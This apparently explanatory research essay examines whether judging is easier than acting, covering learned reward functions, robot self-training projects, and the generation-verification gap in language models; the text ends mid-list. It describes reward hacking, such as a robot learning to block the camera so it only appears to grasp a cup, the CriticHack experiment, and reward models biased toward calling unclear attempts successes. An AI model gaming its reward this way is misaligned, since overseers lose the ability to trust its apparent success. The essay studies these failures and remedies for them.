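The reward function only has to check whether a given setting of the variables satisfies every clause, and it can check all the clauses at once. With 20 variables and 20 clauses, that means 20 checks, but there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible settings. The policy's best first action depends on whether any of these settings works. It should try if one does and give up if none does, so a policy that always chooses correctly has solved 3-SAT.

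In Feng and Zhong's second environment, the agent evaluates a logic circuit one gate at a time and earns a reward of 1 if the circuit's output is true. The table shows what they prove about each environment.

| Environment | Reward and dynamics | Best policy | Best value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | AC⁰ | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Logic circuit | AC⁰ | AC⁰ | P-complete |

AC⁰, the easiest of these classes, contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of simple logic gates with fixed depth and a size that grows only polynomially with n. P-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, but most computer scientists believe that parallel computing can't speed them up much. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving NP-complete problems.

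The results for 3-SAT extend to environments built from any NP-complete problem. They also extend to neural networks with limited numerical precision. A network with a fixed number of layers, and a width that grows polynomially with n, can represent the reward function. No such network can represent the best first action for every n, provided that TC⁰ ≠ NP. (TC⁰ is AC⁰ with extra gates that take a majority vote. The inequality is unproven but widely believed.)

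In the logic circuit, however, the best policy is as easy to represent as the reward by this measure, because the agent can just evaluate the next gate whose inputs are ready. Only the value function is hard to represent, because it has to predict the circuit's output before the agent has evaluated the gates. So Feng and Zhong prove that a policy can be far more complex than its reward function, but not that it always is.

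An earlier paper, *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023), compared reward functions with value functions but not with policies. In its environment, the reward function checks whether the state matches a fixed pattern, while the value function requires a kind of counting that AC⁰ circuits can't do. Feng and Zhong point out that a neural network with a fixed number of layers can do this counting, so the result doesn't show that the value function is harder than the reward function for neural networks to represent.

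All these theorems are about exact representation in specially constructed environments. They don't establish whether training would find the right function, or whether that function would generalise to a held-out goal. A decent but suboptimal policy may also be very simple. For example, in the 3-SAT environment, an agent that always gives up earns at least half the maximum reward without any computation.

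Feng and Zhong also ran an experiment on four simulated control tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. They trained an agent on each task, treated its policy as optimal, and fitted networks of various sizes to the reward, dynamics, policy and value function. In every case, the networks approximated the reward and dynamics best, the policy less well and the value function worst. The data all came from the trained agent's own behaviour, so the experiment shows which functions are easier to fit but doesn't show which transfer better.

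### When acting is easier than judging

The four explanations work best when success is visible in the outcome and the reward function uses the right criteria to detect it. If either condition fails, the policy may do better than the reward function.

A robot might turn a key correctly every time, but a photograph of a locked door can look exactly like one of an unlocked door. If half the test photographs show locked doors, no reward function that receives only the photograph can be right more than half the time on average. More training wouldn't help, because the photograph doesn't show whether the door is locked.

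Fu and colleagues' house tasks may be a milder case. Their cloned policy received an input indicating whether the agent was holding an object, but their reward function did not. This could be one reason why the learned reward function rewarded the agent for carrying an object to its destination without putting it down, but it can't be the only one. When the researchers fitted a reward function directly to the true reward, planning with it solved 87% of the training tasks that involved moving an object, compared with 64% for the reward function learned from demonstrations. Both reward functions appear to have had the same inputs, so those inputs probably contained most of the necessary information.

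Other goals specify how the agent does something, such as "Carry the soup to the table without spilling any". An agent that spilled some and wiped it up could reach the same final state as one that spilled none. AGILE's discriminator receives only states, so it could not tell from the result whether the agent had followed such an instruction.

A reward function that receives the whole episode could do so, but a person would have to watch the episode to label it, instead of just looking at the result. The judgement might also depend on the dynamics again. For example, the reward function might learn to recognise "gently" from the size of a robot's motor commands. It would then reject gentle movements by a heavier robot, which needs stronger commands to move at all.

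The policy may also reach a goal that the reward function fails to recognise, because success looks unfamiliar. Suppose Playground had mushrooms that needed water, as plants do, but changed colour instead of getting bigger, and that the partner called this growing. A policy that had learned to water plants might succeed with mushrooms immediately, but the reward function would probably return 0, because it detects growth by a change in size. Practice wouldn't help, since watering the mushroom would earn no more reward than leaving it alone. IMAGINE's agent had the opposite problem when it first tried to grow plants.

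### Is checking easier in general?

Leike and colleagues base their proposal partly on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They count evaluation as easier if it takes less labour, requires fewer insights, or has lower computational complexity.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people overestimate how often checking a solution is easier than finding one. They often appeal to the belief that P ≠ NP, which means that for some problems, finding a solution is much harder than checking one. But NP consists roughly of the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so Wentworth argues that the belief supports only the weaker claim that checking is easier than finding *among problems where checking is easy*.

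His counterexample concerns computer programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Writing one is trivial, but no algorithm can check correctly for every program whether it halts.

One reply is that this compares writing an easy program with checking the hardest ones. A reward function for writing programs that halt could reject any program that doesn't *obviously* halt. If it accepted only programs without loops or recursion, it would reject many correct programs but never accept an incorrect one, giving it low recall but perfect precision. An agent could still learn from it to write programs that halt. This works less well if the task requires a complicated program, because the reward function might reject every correct solution.

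Leike and colleagues themselves give yes-or-no questions as an exception, because checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as answering the question. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

A result can be much easier to check when it comes with an explanation. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large primes, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the factors are also given, a computer can quickly multiply them and test that each is prime. Similarly, giving a learned reward function an explanation adds information to its input, so it no longer has to base its score on the result alone.

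Explanations are less useful for showing that something is *absent*. Wei points out that building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, while anyone can quickly check whether it works. But a quick check won't reveal whether the site has a security flaw. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike suggests that one language model could point out possible bugs in another's code, because a person can confirm a bug much more easily than find it. This helps with the bugs that the model reports, but confirming a hundred of them doesn't prove that there are no others, and any that remain may be ones that neither the model nor the person can recognise.

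The two sides also disagree about what the lack of known counterexamples shows. Wentworth argues that this lack isn't strong evidence that such flaws are rare, because people would mostly fail to notice flaws that are too hard to check. The other side replies that software provides an independent test, since someone who claims to have found a security flaw can prove it by breaking into the system, even if nobody can follow their reasoning.

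In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to whether checking work is generally easy. If it is, people can delegate difficult work and rely on inspecting the results. Otherwise, they may accept work with serious faults they can't see.

A learned reward function only has to judge the states its policy produces, rather than every possible solution. But training pushes the policy toward whatever states the reward function accepts. If the reward function wrongly accepts some states that are easier to reach than real successes, the policy will tend to learn to reach those instead.

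## Can an agent that judges better than it acts train itself?

An agent that judges better than it acts can sometimes train itself, although a person has usually had to help. IMAGINE's agent learned to water plants by practising with its own learned reward function, but that function received an exact numerical description of every object. Since 2025, researchers have tried the same idea with robots and video games, where the reward function has to judge from images.

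### What self-training needs

Training a policy with a learned reward function R improves the policy only if R is accurate in the states the policy reaches. Those states may look quite different from the examples R learned from.

Training still favours success when R gives most of its rewards to failed attempts, as long as successful attempts earn more on average than failed ones. Mistakes do more harm when R reliably rewards one particular kind of failure, because the policy can learn to repeat it.

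The policy also needs something to learn from. It has to succeed occasionally, or R has to give partial credit for getting closer.

R also has to stay accurate as the policy changes. Someone may have checked R on the policy's early attempts, but training moves the policy away from those and towards whatever R scores highly.

### Results with robots and games

Four projects from 2025 and 2026 give an idea of what self-training can achieve. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) taught a two-armed robot from written instructions. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) let robots practise pushing objects around a table. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team at Google DeepMind, 2025) had an agent practise in a video game. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm on scores from a general-purpose reward model.

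| Project and task | Before practice | After practice | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND, five tabletop tasks | 12% | 68% | Confirms successes, resets the scene |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues, pushing blocks | 62–63% | 87–88% | One operator resets three or four robots |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues, pushing a banana | 63% | 85% | An operator can end an attempt |
| SIMA 2, fixed set of game tasks | Under a quarter of tasks | All tasks | People chose the tasks |
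| Lee and colleagues, moving a toy monkey | 5% | 50% | No human rewards |
| Lee and colleagues, opening a drawer | 10% | 80% | No human rewards |

The figures are success rates, except those for SIMA 2, which are the shares of tasks on which it scored above a pass mark. The reward model used to train SIMA 2 also determined whether it had passed.

### ReWiND: rewarding progress

ReWiND's reward function takes the instruction and the video so far, and estimates how far the attempt has progressed as a number between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues trained it on about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's surroundings, plus part of a large public collection of robot demonstrations.

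For a video of T frames, the first part of the training loss is

Σ (R(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T)² + Σ R(o′₁…o′ₜ, z)²

where z is the instruction, o₁…oₜ are the first t frames of a matching video and o′₁…o′ₜ are frames from an unrelated one. The loss is smallest when the estimate rises steadily from 0 to 1 on the matching video and stays at 0 on the unrelated one.

Demonstrations almost always succeed, while a policy that is still learning mostly fails. A reward function trained only on successes may give high scores to failures. Zhang and colleagues therefore required the rewards to be accurate on the policy's own attempts as well as on demonstrations. Collecting real failures takes a lot of work, so they made artificial ones by running videos backwards.

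Suppose a ten-frame video shows a robot picking up a cup. The training program might play frames 1 to 6 and then frames 5, 4 and 3, so that the robot appears to drop the cup. The targets for these nine frames are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A second part of the loss penalises squared errors on these targets, which teaches the reward function to lower its estimate after a setback.

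To test this, Zhang and colleagues took 17 simulated tasks absent from the training data and collected failures, near-successes and successes from policies at various stages of learning. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one, to measure how well the rewards ranked these attempts. They also measured whether the reward rose during successful demonstrations of the new tasks.

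| Version of the reward function | Rise during demonstrations | Ranking of policy attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| No reversed videos | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Position of every frame given as an input | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| No demonstrations from the robot's own surroundings | 0.77 | 0.18 |

The last version did almost as well as the full one on new demonstrations but could barely rank the policy's attempts. Testing it only on demonstrations would have missed this problem. The full version marks only the first frame. Giving the reward function the position of every frame even improved its score on demonstrations, probably because it could then predict more progress for later frames whatever they showed.

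The policy then practised eight new simulated tasks, which Zhang and colleagues chose partly because the starting policy already behaved reasonably on them. Its success rate rose from near zero to 79% (an average over the middle half of the results). On the real robot, an hour of practice raised its average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%. That average includes two tasks that resembled the training tasks. The other three were new because of clutter, the arrangement of the objects or the wording of the instruction.

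ReWiND is not full self-training either, because a person confirmed each success during practice. This confirmation earned the agent a bonus and ended the attempt. Zhang and colleagues could not replace the person with a cut-off on R's scores, because the range of scores varied between new tasks. The scores often showed which of two attempts had got further, but they did not reliably show whether an attempt had succeeded.

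### Counting the steps that remain

Ghasemipour and colleagues removed the person from the scoring. They fine-tuned a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, on human demonstrations. The model learned both to choose the next action and to predict the number of steps remaining before the goal. If d(o, g) is the predicted number of steps from image o to goal g, the reward for one step is

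r = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g)

An action that lowers the prediction from 12 steps to 10 earns a reward of 2. If the robot then drops what it is holding and the prediction jumps to 25, the robot loses 15. When the prediction falls below a small threshold, the system counts the attempt as a success and ends it. A frozen copy of the model computes the rewards and detects success while another copy practises.

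This reward is closer to a value function than to a test for success. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that −d is the demonstrators' value function if each step before the goal has a reward of −1. It therefore depends on the dynamics and on how the demonstrators acted, so there is less reason to expect it to transfer than to expect a simple test of whether the goal has been reached to do so.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested this by replacing the blocks that people pushed around a table in the demonstrations with an artificial banana, which tends to spin when pushed in the wrong place. In about eight hours on two robots, the policy learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips, and the success rate rose from 63% to 85%. The predicted number of steps can't have been exact for an object that moves so differently, but it was evidently still a useful guide to progress. The policy also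 had plenty of successes to learn from, since it succeeded more than half the time from the start.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also tested how much the quality of the reward matters by keeping the same starting policies and computing the rewards with different models. One model had trained on images and text together before it trained on any robot data, another had trained on them separately, and a third started from random weights. The jointly trained model led to the best policies, and the one with random weights led to the worst. Practice produced better policies with the jointly trained model and 20% of the robot demonstrations than with the separately trained model and 80%.

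The method still needed one human operator to put blocks back on the table when they fell off and to shuffle them if a robot had gone five minutes without a change. In a simulated task in which two robot arms fit a peg into a socket, the cameras could not show whether the peg was fully inserted, so the simulator supplied a bonus when it was.

### SIMA 2

SIMA 2 plays 3D video games from the images on the screen, using a keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team built it by fine-tuning Google's Gemini model on recorded play. When SIMA 2 practises, a separate Gemini model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and 50 or more counts as a success. The team chose the scoring instructions by comparing the resulting scores with people's preferences between pairs of attempts.

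Gemini seems to be much better at judging these games than at playing them. Without fine-tuning on game actions, two Gemini models completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of the tasks in SIMA 2's training games. Part of the difficulty was producing actions in the right format, though the team put considerable effort into prompts to help with this. Yet the scores Gemini gave were good enough to train SIMA 2 in a game that was not in its earlier training or its recorded play.

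That game was ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village. SIMA 2 practised a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. At first it passed fewer than a quarter of them, but eventually it passed them all and scored higher on average than people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

These scores came from the reward model that SIMA 2 had trained on, so they would also have risen if the agent had learned to exploit that model's mistakes. In a separate test, the SIMA Team had Gemini generate the practice tasks as well as score them, then gave the resulting agent instructions by hand. It got much further in the game than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour. This result is more convincing because building a shelter depends on the game's rules rather than on Gemini's score for a video.

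### How well do robotic reward models judge new tasks?

Lee and colleagues measured their reward model's accuracy directly. The model scores a video of a finished attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Public robot data consist mostly of successes, so the researchers created failures by pairing successful videos with a different instruction or cutting them short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot.

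On task descriptions absent from training, the larger of their two models was off by an average of 0.665 points, compared with 0.892 for the model they had started from and 0.691 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

The robot experiments tested the same learning algorithm with rewards from different sources. With a person giving the rewards, the robot succeeded in 75% of attempts on the toy monkey task and 90% on the drawer task, compared with 50% and 80% with the learned reward. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so even the 25-point difference might partly be luck. With rewards from another model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which had an average error of 0.906 on the benchmark, the success rates were only 10% and 45%.

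*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is a broader test with less encouraging results. It tested how well 13 models could judge whether robots had succeeded in 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It scored them by *balanced accuracy*, the average of their accuracy on successes and their accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Lee and colleagues' larger model scored 0.62, lower than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

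The different kinds of failure may partly explain why a model that led one benchmark did poorly on another. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that artificial failures can leave traces that a model learns to recognise, while three-quarters of the failures in their own test occurred naturally. But Lee and colleagues' model also led on the natural failures in its own benchmark. Those failures came from the same project as some of the model's training data, so familiarity with the robot and the camera may also have helped it.

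The models did best when they could judge success from which object had moved. When success depended on contact, as in fitting parts together, none scored above 0.60. The camera may not show whether a peg is fully in its hole.

Within a single source, accuracy can be much higher. *TOPReward* (2026) asks a general vision-language model whether the robot has completed the task, then derives a score from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. On 279 attempts by one family of low-cost robot arms, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time. The figure for *Robometer* (2026), which was trained specifically as a reward model, was 93.0%.

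*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best models ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones. But their moment-by-moment scores tracked how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than the state of the task. If a robot puts a cup on a shelf and then knocks it off, the score may keep rising. None of the models flagged when the camera view missed the decisive detail.

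### A correct reward that the agent never earns

Like DQN in Fu and colleagues' houses, an agent that almost never succeeds learns almost nothing from a correct reward.

In ReWiND's robot experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a comparison agent that was rewarded only for completing the task. This reward was correct by definition, but the agent's success rate on the eight new simulated tasks stayed near zero, slightly below that of a policy with no practice. Adding the imperfect progress estimates to the same reward raised the success rate to 79%.

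Even occasional success can be too little. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) includes a bound on how fast training raises the probability of a rewarded output. Suppose there are only two outcomes. The agent succeeds with probability p, and a success earns Δ more than a failure on average. For the simplest kind of policy, with no penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour, p then grows at the rate

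2 × Δ × p² × (1 − p)²

With Δ = 1, an agent that succeeds half the time improves at a rate of 0.125, while one that succeeds 1% of the time improves at about 0.0002, more than 600 times slower. The p² factor arises because rare successes contribute little to each update, and each update changes the probability of rare behaviour only slightly.

Robots therefore rarely begin practising without earlier training. In all four projects, the policy had first learned from demonstrations or recorded play. But Zhang and colleagues found that practice did not help a policy that confidently performed the wrong task, partly because their training method kept it close to its original behaviour.

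Graded rewards help because the agent can improve before it succeeds. Lee and colleagues compared a learned reward for success alone with learned rewards for progress on three simulated tasks. The progress rewards trained policies almost as well as the true success reward did, while the learned success reward did much worse. This may be because a small error in a progress score matters less than mistaking a failure for a success.

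A progress estimate can be crude and still be useful. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, scored images by their similarity to a written description of the goal, with a penalty for resembling the starting scene. The score rose in only 72% of the steps from one stage of a task to the next. They added the score to hand-written rewards that already guided the robot, so their results don't show that it could train a policy by itself.

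### When the policy learns to produce false positives

A more serious problem is that a policy may learn to fail in a way that R scores as success. For example, a robot that has to pick up a cup might place its gripper between the cup and the camera, so that it only appears to be holding the cup.

Suppose R accepts 90% of real grasps, all of these lookalikes and 2% of other failures. At first, the robot grasps the cup in 20% of attempts and produces a lookalike in 1%. On these attempts, R has a precision of 0.87, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.89, which looks quite good.

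In each round, an idealised learning algorithm multiplies the probability of each kind of behaviour by e^r, where r is that behaviour's average reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

| Round | Real grasps | Lookalikes | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 88% | 7% | 0.87 |
| 30 | 50% | 50% | 0.95 |
| 60 | 5% | 95% | 1.00 |

Training increases real success at first, because ordinary failures earn almost no reward. Once those failures are rare, the main effect of further training is to replace grasps, which earn 0.9, with lookalikes, which earn slightly more at 1. The learned reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect when real success starts to fall.

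Robot experiments have shown some of the same signs. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that success rates could peak and then fall as training continued. They suspect that the policy over-optimised the learned reward, but they leave the cause to future work. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment called CriticHack, in which training against a frozen learned reward increased both successes and cases where the robot handled the wrong object. The success rate alone would not have shown the increase in wrong-object errors.

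Current reward models may be prone to this. Navasardyan and colleagues found that they had a systematic bias towards answering "success" when the evidence was unclear. Giving the models more time to reason didn't reduce the bias, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. If unclear images earn rewards, a policy can increase its reward by making its attempts harder to see.

### Why an accurate reward function can be a poor teacher

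Low average error on a test set does not rule out the cup problem. Suppose R is completely wrong about one kind of final state that makes up a thousandth of the test set, and right about everything else. Its average error is 0.001, but if a policy learns to finish every attempt in such a state, R will be wrong every time.

A guarantee is possible but requires much more accuracy. If R is never wrong by more than 0.01 about any final state, the best policy according to R earns at most 0.02 less true reward than the truly best policy, because R can overrate the first by at most 0.01 and underrate the second by at most 0.01. If the rarest kind of state makes up a thousandth of the test set, the average error has to be below 0.00001 to ensure that R's error is within 0.01 for every kind of state. If the test set leaves out a kind of state, no average error is low enough to ensure this.

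Accuracy is also a poor measure of how large the differences between rewards are. In the formula for the growth of p, a reward function that always scores successes 0.01 above failures has Δ = 0.01, while one that randomly accepts 77% of successes and 23% of failures has Δ = 0.54. The formula gives 54 times faster learning with the second function, even though the first ranks every attempt correctly. Multiplying the rewards by 100 would fix this in theory, but R's scores might also vary by 0.1 with the lighting, and multiplying them would amplify that variation too.

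The same formula implies that a reward function can train one policy well and another poorly. If R distinguishes near-successes from successes but gives every other attempt the same score, it can improve a policy that often comes close, but not one that never gets near the goal.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out simulated attempts and the success of policies trained with it. However, their comparison included reward models from early in training, and the difference in results between a bad reward model and a good one is easier to detect than the differences among several good ones.

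Of two older reward functions in the ReWiND study, the one that ranked policy attempts better trained worse policies in simulation. LIV-FT ranked attempts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.47. VLC tended to rank them the wrong way round, at −0.18, but the policies it trained did better, with a success rate of about 40%. On the real robot, VLC raised the success rate only from 8% to 10%. *TOPReward* distinguished successes from failures very well, but giving more weight to high-scoring data raised a robot's score for putting a toy car in a box only from 2 out of 10, with ordinary behavioural cloning, to 3.

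### Keeping the reward function right

The obvious remedy for new mistakes is to retrain R on the policy's new attempts. AGILE did this throughout its original training, and Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest making step predictions more reliable by labelling robots' own attempts. The labels must come from a source other than R, because R would label its own false positives as successes.

A person may not need to check many attempts. In the cup example, about 8% of the rewards in round 5 go to lookalikes, so someone who checks 35 randomly chosen rewarded attempts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If only 1% of the rewards were wrong, they would need 299 checks for the same chance. It makes sense to keep checking during training, because a fault too rare to notice at first becomes easier to find as the policy exploits it. The same checks can show when to stop training.

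Another remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of reward functions that score the same attempt. Suppose three functions each accept 90% of successes and 10% of lookalikes, with independent errors, and the agent gets a reward only if all three accept. It then gets a reward for 73% of successes (0.9³) but only 0.1% of lookalikes (0.1³). But if all three make the same mistake, the ensemble won't catch it. This is a real risk with vision-language models, because they share a tendency to call unclear attempts successes. A second camera might help more than a second model, because the gripper can't easily block both views of the cup.

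Better images can also help a single model. Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the images to the area that showed whether the robot had succeeded, which improved their best model by about two percentage points without further training.

Liang and colleagues argue that the harder a system optimises a reward, the more accurate the reward needs to be. In the cup example, if the untrained robot made four attempts and kept the highest-scoring one, there would be only a 4% chance that any of the four was a lookalike. After 60 rounds of training on the same reward function, 95% of the robot's attempts are lookalikes.

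## Is judging also easier than doing for language models?

Language models often recognise a correct answer more reliably than they produce one. But the difference varies a lot with the task, and sometimes they produce correct answers more reliably than they recognise them.

### The model as policy and as judge

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, the state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The judge is either a separate reward model or the same language model instructed to grade the answer.

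The analogy with language models is loose. A single network may both write and grade, so a gap in its knowledge can affect both, much as the word "flower" did in Playground. The dynamics are also trivial and can't change between training and test, because choosing a token only adds it to the text. One of the main reasons to expect judgement to transfer further than action therefore doesn't apply until the model operates a website or a robot. Many questions also need only a one-step answer, such as "Paris", so errors can't compound over a long sequence.

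Outsiders also have trouble telling which tasks are zero-shot for a model, because they rarely know what it was trained on. Most studies therefore compare how well a model answers and grades the same kind of question, without testing whether either ability generalises to new kinds.

### Measuring the gap

The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a model produces correct answers and how well it, or a model trained for the purpose, recognises them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure it by how much the judge's selection improves a set of answers. The model writes many answers to each question, the judge scores them, and the researchers keep only those with high scores:

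gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time, and its judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. Of all answers, 16% are correct and accepted (0.2 × 0.8), and another 16% are incorrect and accepted (0.8 × 0.2). Half of the accepted answers are therefore correct, compared with 20% of all answers, which gives a gap of 30 percentage points.

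A user who wants one answer might have the model write eight and let the judge pick one it accepts, or any one if it rejects them all.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| One answer is correct | 20% |
| The judge's pick from eight answers is correct | 48% |
| At least one of the eight answers is correct | 83% |

The last figure, 1 − 0.8⁸, is the accuracy a perfect judge would achieve, and researchers call it pass@8. So this judge adds 28 points to the model's accuracy, and would add another 35 if it made no mistakes.

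The gap depends on the model's accuracy as well as the judge's. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same judge would raise its accuracy only to 98.7%, a gap of 3.7 points. Song and colleagues therefore also report a *relative gap*, which divides the gap by the room left for improvement. This gives 0.38 in the first case (30/80) and 0.74 in the second (3.7/5). They point out that a strong model's few errors are likely to be subtle, so the judge would probably be less accurate in practice. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, the gap is zero however good the judge is, because there are no other answers to choose from.

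### Maths, puzzles and trivia

Song and colleagues had models from 2023 and 2024 write 128 answers to each question and then grade their own answers. On school and competition maths, the smallest models benefited very little from grading themselves, even though they answered some questions correctly. Most larger models did benefit, and with some grading methods the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model.

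Results were more surprising on two other tasks, a set of 3,610 trivia questions and a set of 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. The table shows the results for three sizes of the model Qwen-2, measured in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, accuracy | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Trivia, gap in points | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
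| Sudoku, accuracy | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Sudoku, gap in points | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

On sudoku, the largest model's selection nearly tripled its accuracy, from 8.8% to 25.8%. The smaller models gained nothing, although checking a sudoku grid takes very little computation. An easy check helps only if the model has learned to carry it out. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training text contained plenty of maths checking but little sudoku checking.

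Even the largest model gained almost nothing from grading its own answers to trivia questions. If a model's training data didn't include who won a prize, its answer is a guess with no reasoning steps to check.

When one model graded answers written by another, the gap grew with the grader's training computation and shrank with the writer's. A weak grader did not reliably help a strong writer.

Repeated self-training soon stopped helping. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for large and small models. The models' answers also became less varied. They became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, perhaps because they had rejected rare correct answers. Some of the apparent improvement was only better formatting. After one round, two of the models scored higher than their own selected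 answers had, because they had learned to write the final answer in the form the marking program expected.

### Learning a fact and replacing it

A gap between judging and doing can also appear for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, to control what their models had read. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten differently worded sentences for each fact. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models to state each fact, confirm it and reject a false version.

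Every model learned to recognise the invented facts before it could state them. For a while, a model could confirm the cure well above chance but almost never name it. Further training usually closed the gap. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

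Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor recognise the results of events with little coverage. With more coverage, they could recognise the result but not state it, and with still more they could do both. They did not become good at both for lottery numbers from any year.

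This may explain the lack of a gap on trivia. A model might reliably answer some of the questions and be unable to answer the rest, with few in between. The studies also used different wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false versions, while Song and colleagues' models had to reject their own mistakes, which are presumably the ones a model rates most plausible.

Changing a fact produced the opposite result. Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences with a new answer and continued training. The models soon gave only the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one, because no training sentence had stated that the old answer was now false. News reports often leave this out too. For example, an article that names a country's new president may not say that the previous one no longer holds the office.

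### From easy problems to hard ones

A closer equivalent of zero-shot reward generalisation is to train a judge on easy problems and test it on hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition maths problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. They trained both the policy and the judge on levels 1 to 3. The judge was a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer.

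They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning on problems of all levels. For the hard problems, levels 4 and 5, all the reward came from the judge. The table shows accuracy before and after training for two sets of worked solutions.

| Training solutions | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 28.2% → 45.4% | 12.2% → 14.9% |
| MetaMath | 44.1% → 53.8% | 14.9% → 16.0% |

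Sun and colleagues emphasise the overall accuracy with MetaMath, 34.0%, which was slightly better than the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all five levels. But most of the improvement was on easy problems. The averages imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the rise in accuracy on hard problems from 14.9% to 16.0% was a rise from 39 correct answers to 42. Reinforcement learning on easy problems alone, without the judge, gave 40. With PRM800K, the counts were 32 before training, 39 with the judge and 37 without it. These differences are too small to show that training with the judge made the policy better at solving hard problems.

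The evidence is better when the judge only has to choose between answers. Sun and colleagues trained a judge on introductory programming problems, then had it choose among solutions to 300 harder ones, of the kind used in job interviews. A model with 34 billion parameters solved 3.3% of these with a single solution per problem, and 10.7% when the judge picked from 16. On maths, weighting a vote among many answers by the judge's scores also beat a plain majority vote, by a wider margin on the hard problems.

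Sun and colleagues concluded that judges generalise from easy to hard better than policies do. The selection results show that the judge remained useful on hard problems, but the researchers measured its effect on final answers rather than the accuracy of its judgements. The policies also generalised fairly well. With PRM800K, the larger model scored 24.8% after training on worked solutions to easy problems and 25.6% after training on solutions to problems at every level. With MetaMath, the scores were 32.2% and 35.4%.

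### Why train a judge first?

Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which a person reads two answers and picks the better one. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, uses these comparisons to adjust the policy directly, making preferred answers more likely. A longer method trains a reward model on the comparisons, then trains the policy on the reward model's scores. The longer method usually works better, even though the reward model can't contain any information about people's preferences that wasn't already in the comparisons. This might be because a judge, such as the reward model, is easier to learn than a policy.

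Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that the two routes lead to the same policy under idealised conditions, including equally flexible policies and reward models. They then compared the routes on a real task, summarising online posts, and used DPO for both to keep the comparison fair. In the longer route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, the longer route won about 10 to 12 percentage points more of its comparisons, whether the models were trained on all of the data or only part of it.

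Swamy and colleagues argue that this is because a good judge of summaries is simpler than a good writer of them. A network can learn a simple judge from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that do well according to some simple judge, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

If this is right, the longer route should lose its advantage when judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

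- They asked for summaries of only two words, which makes writing simpler. The longer route's advantage shrank to about one point at most.
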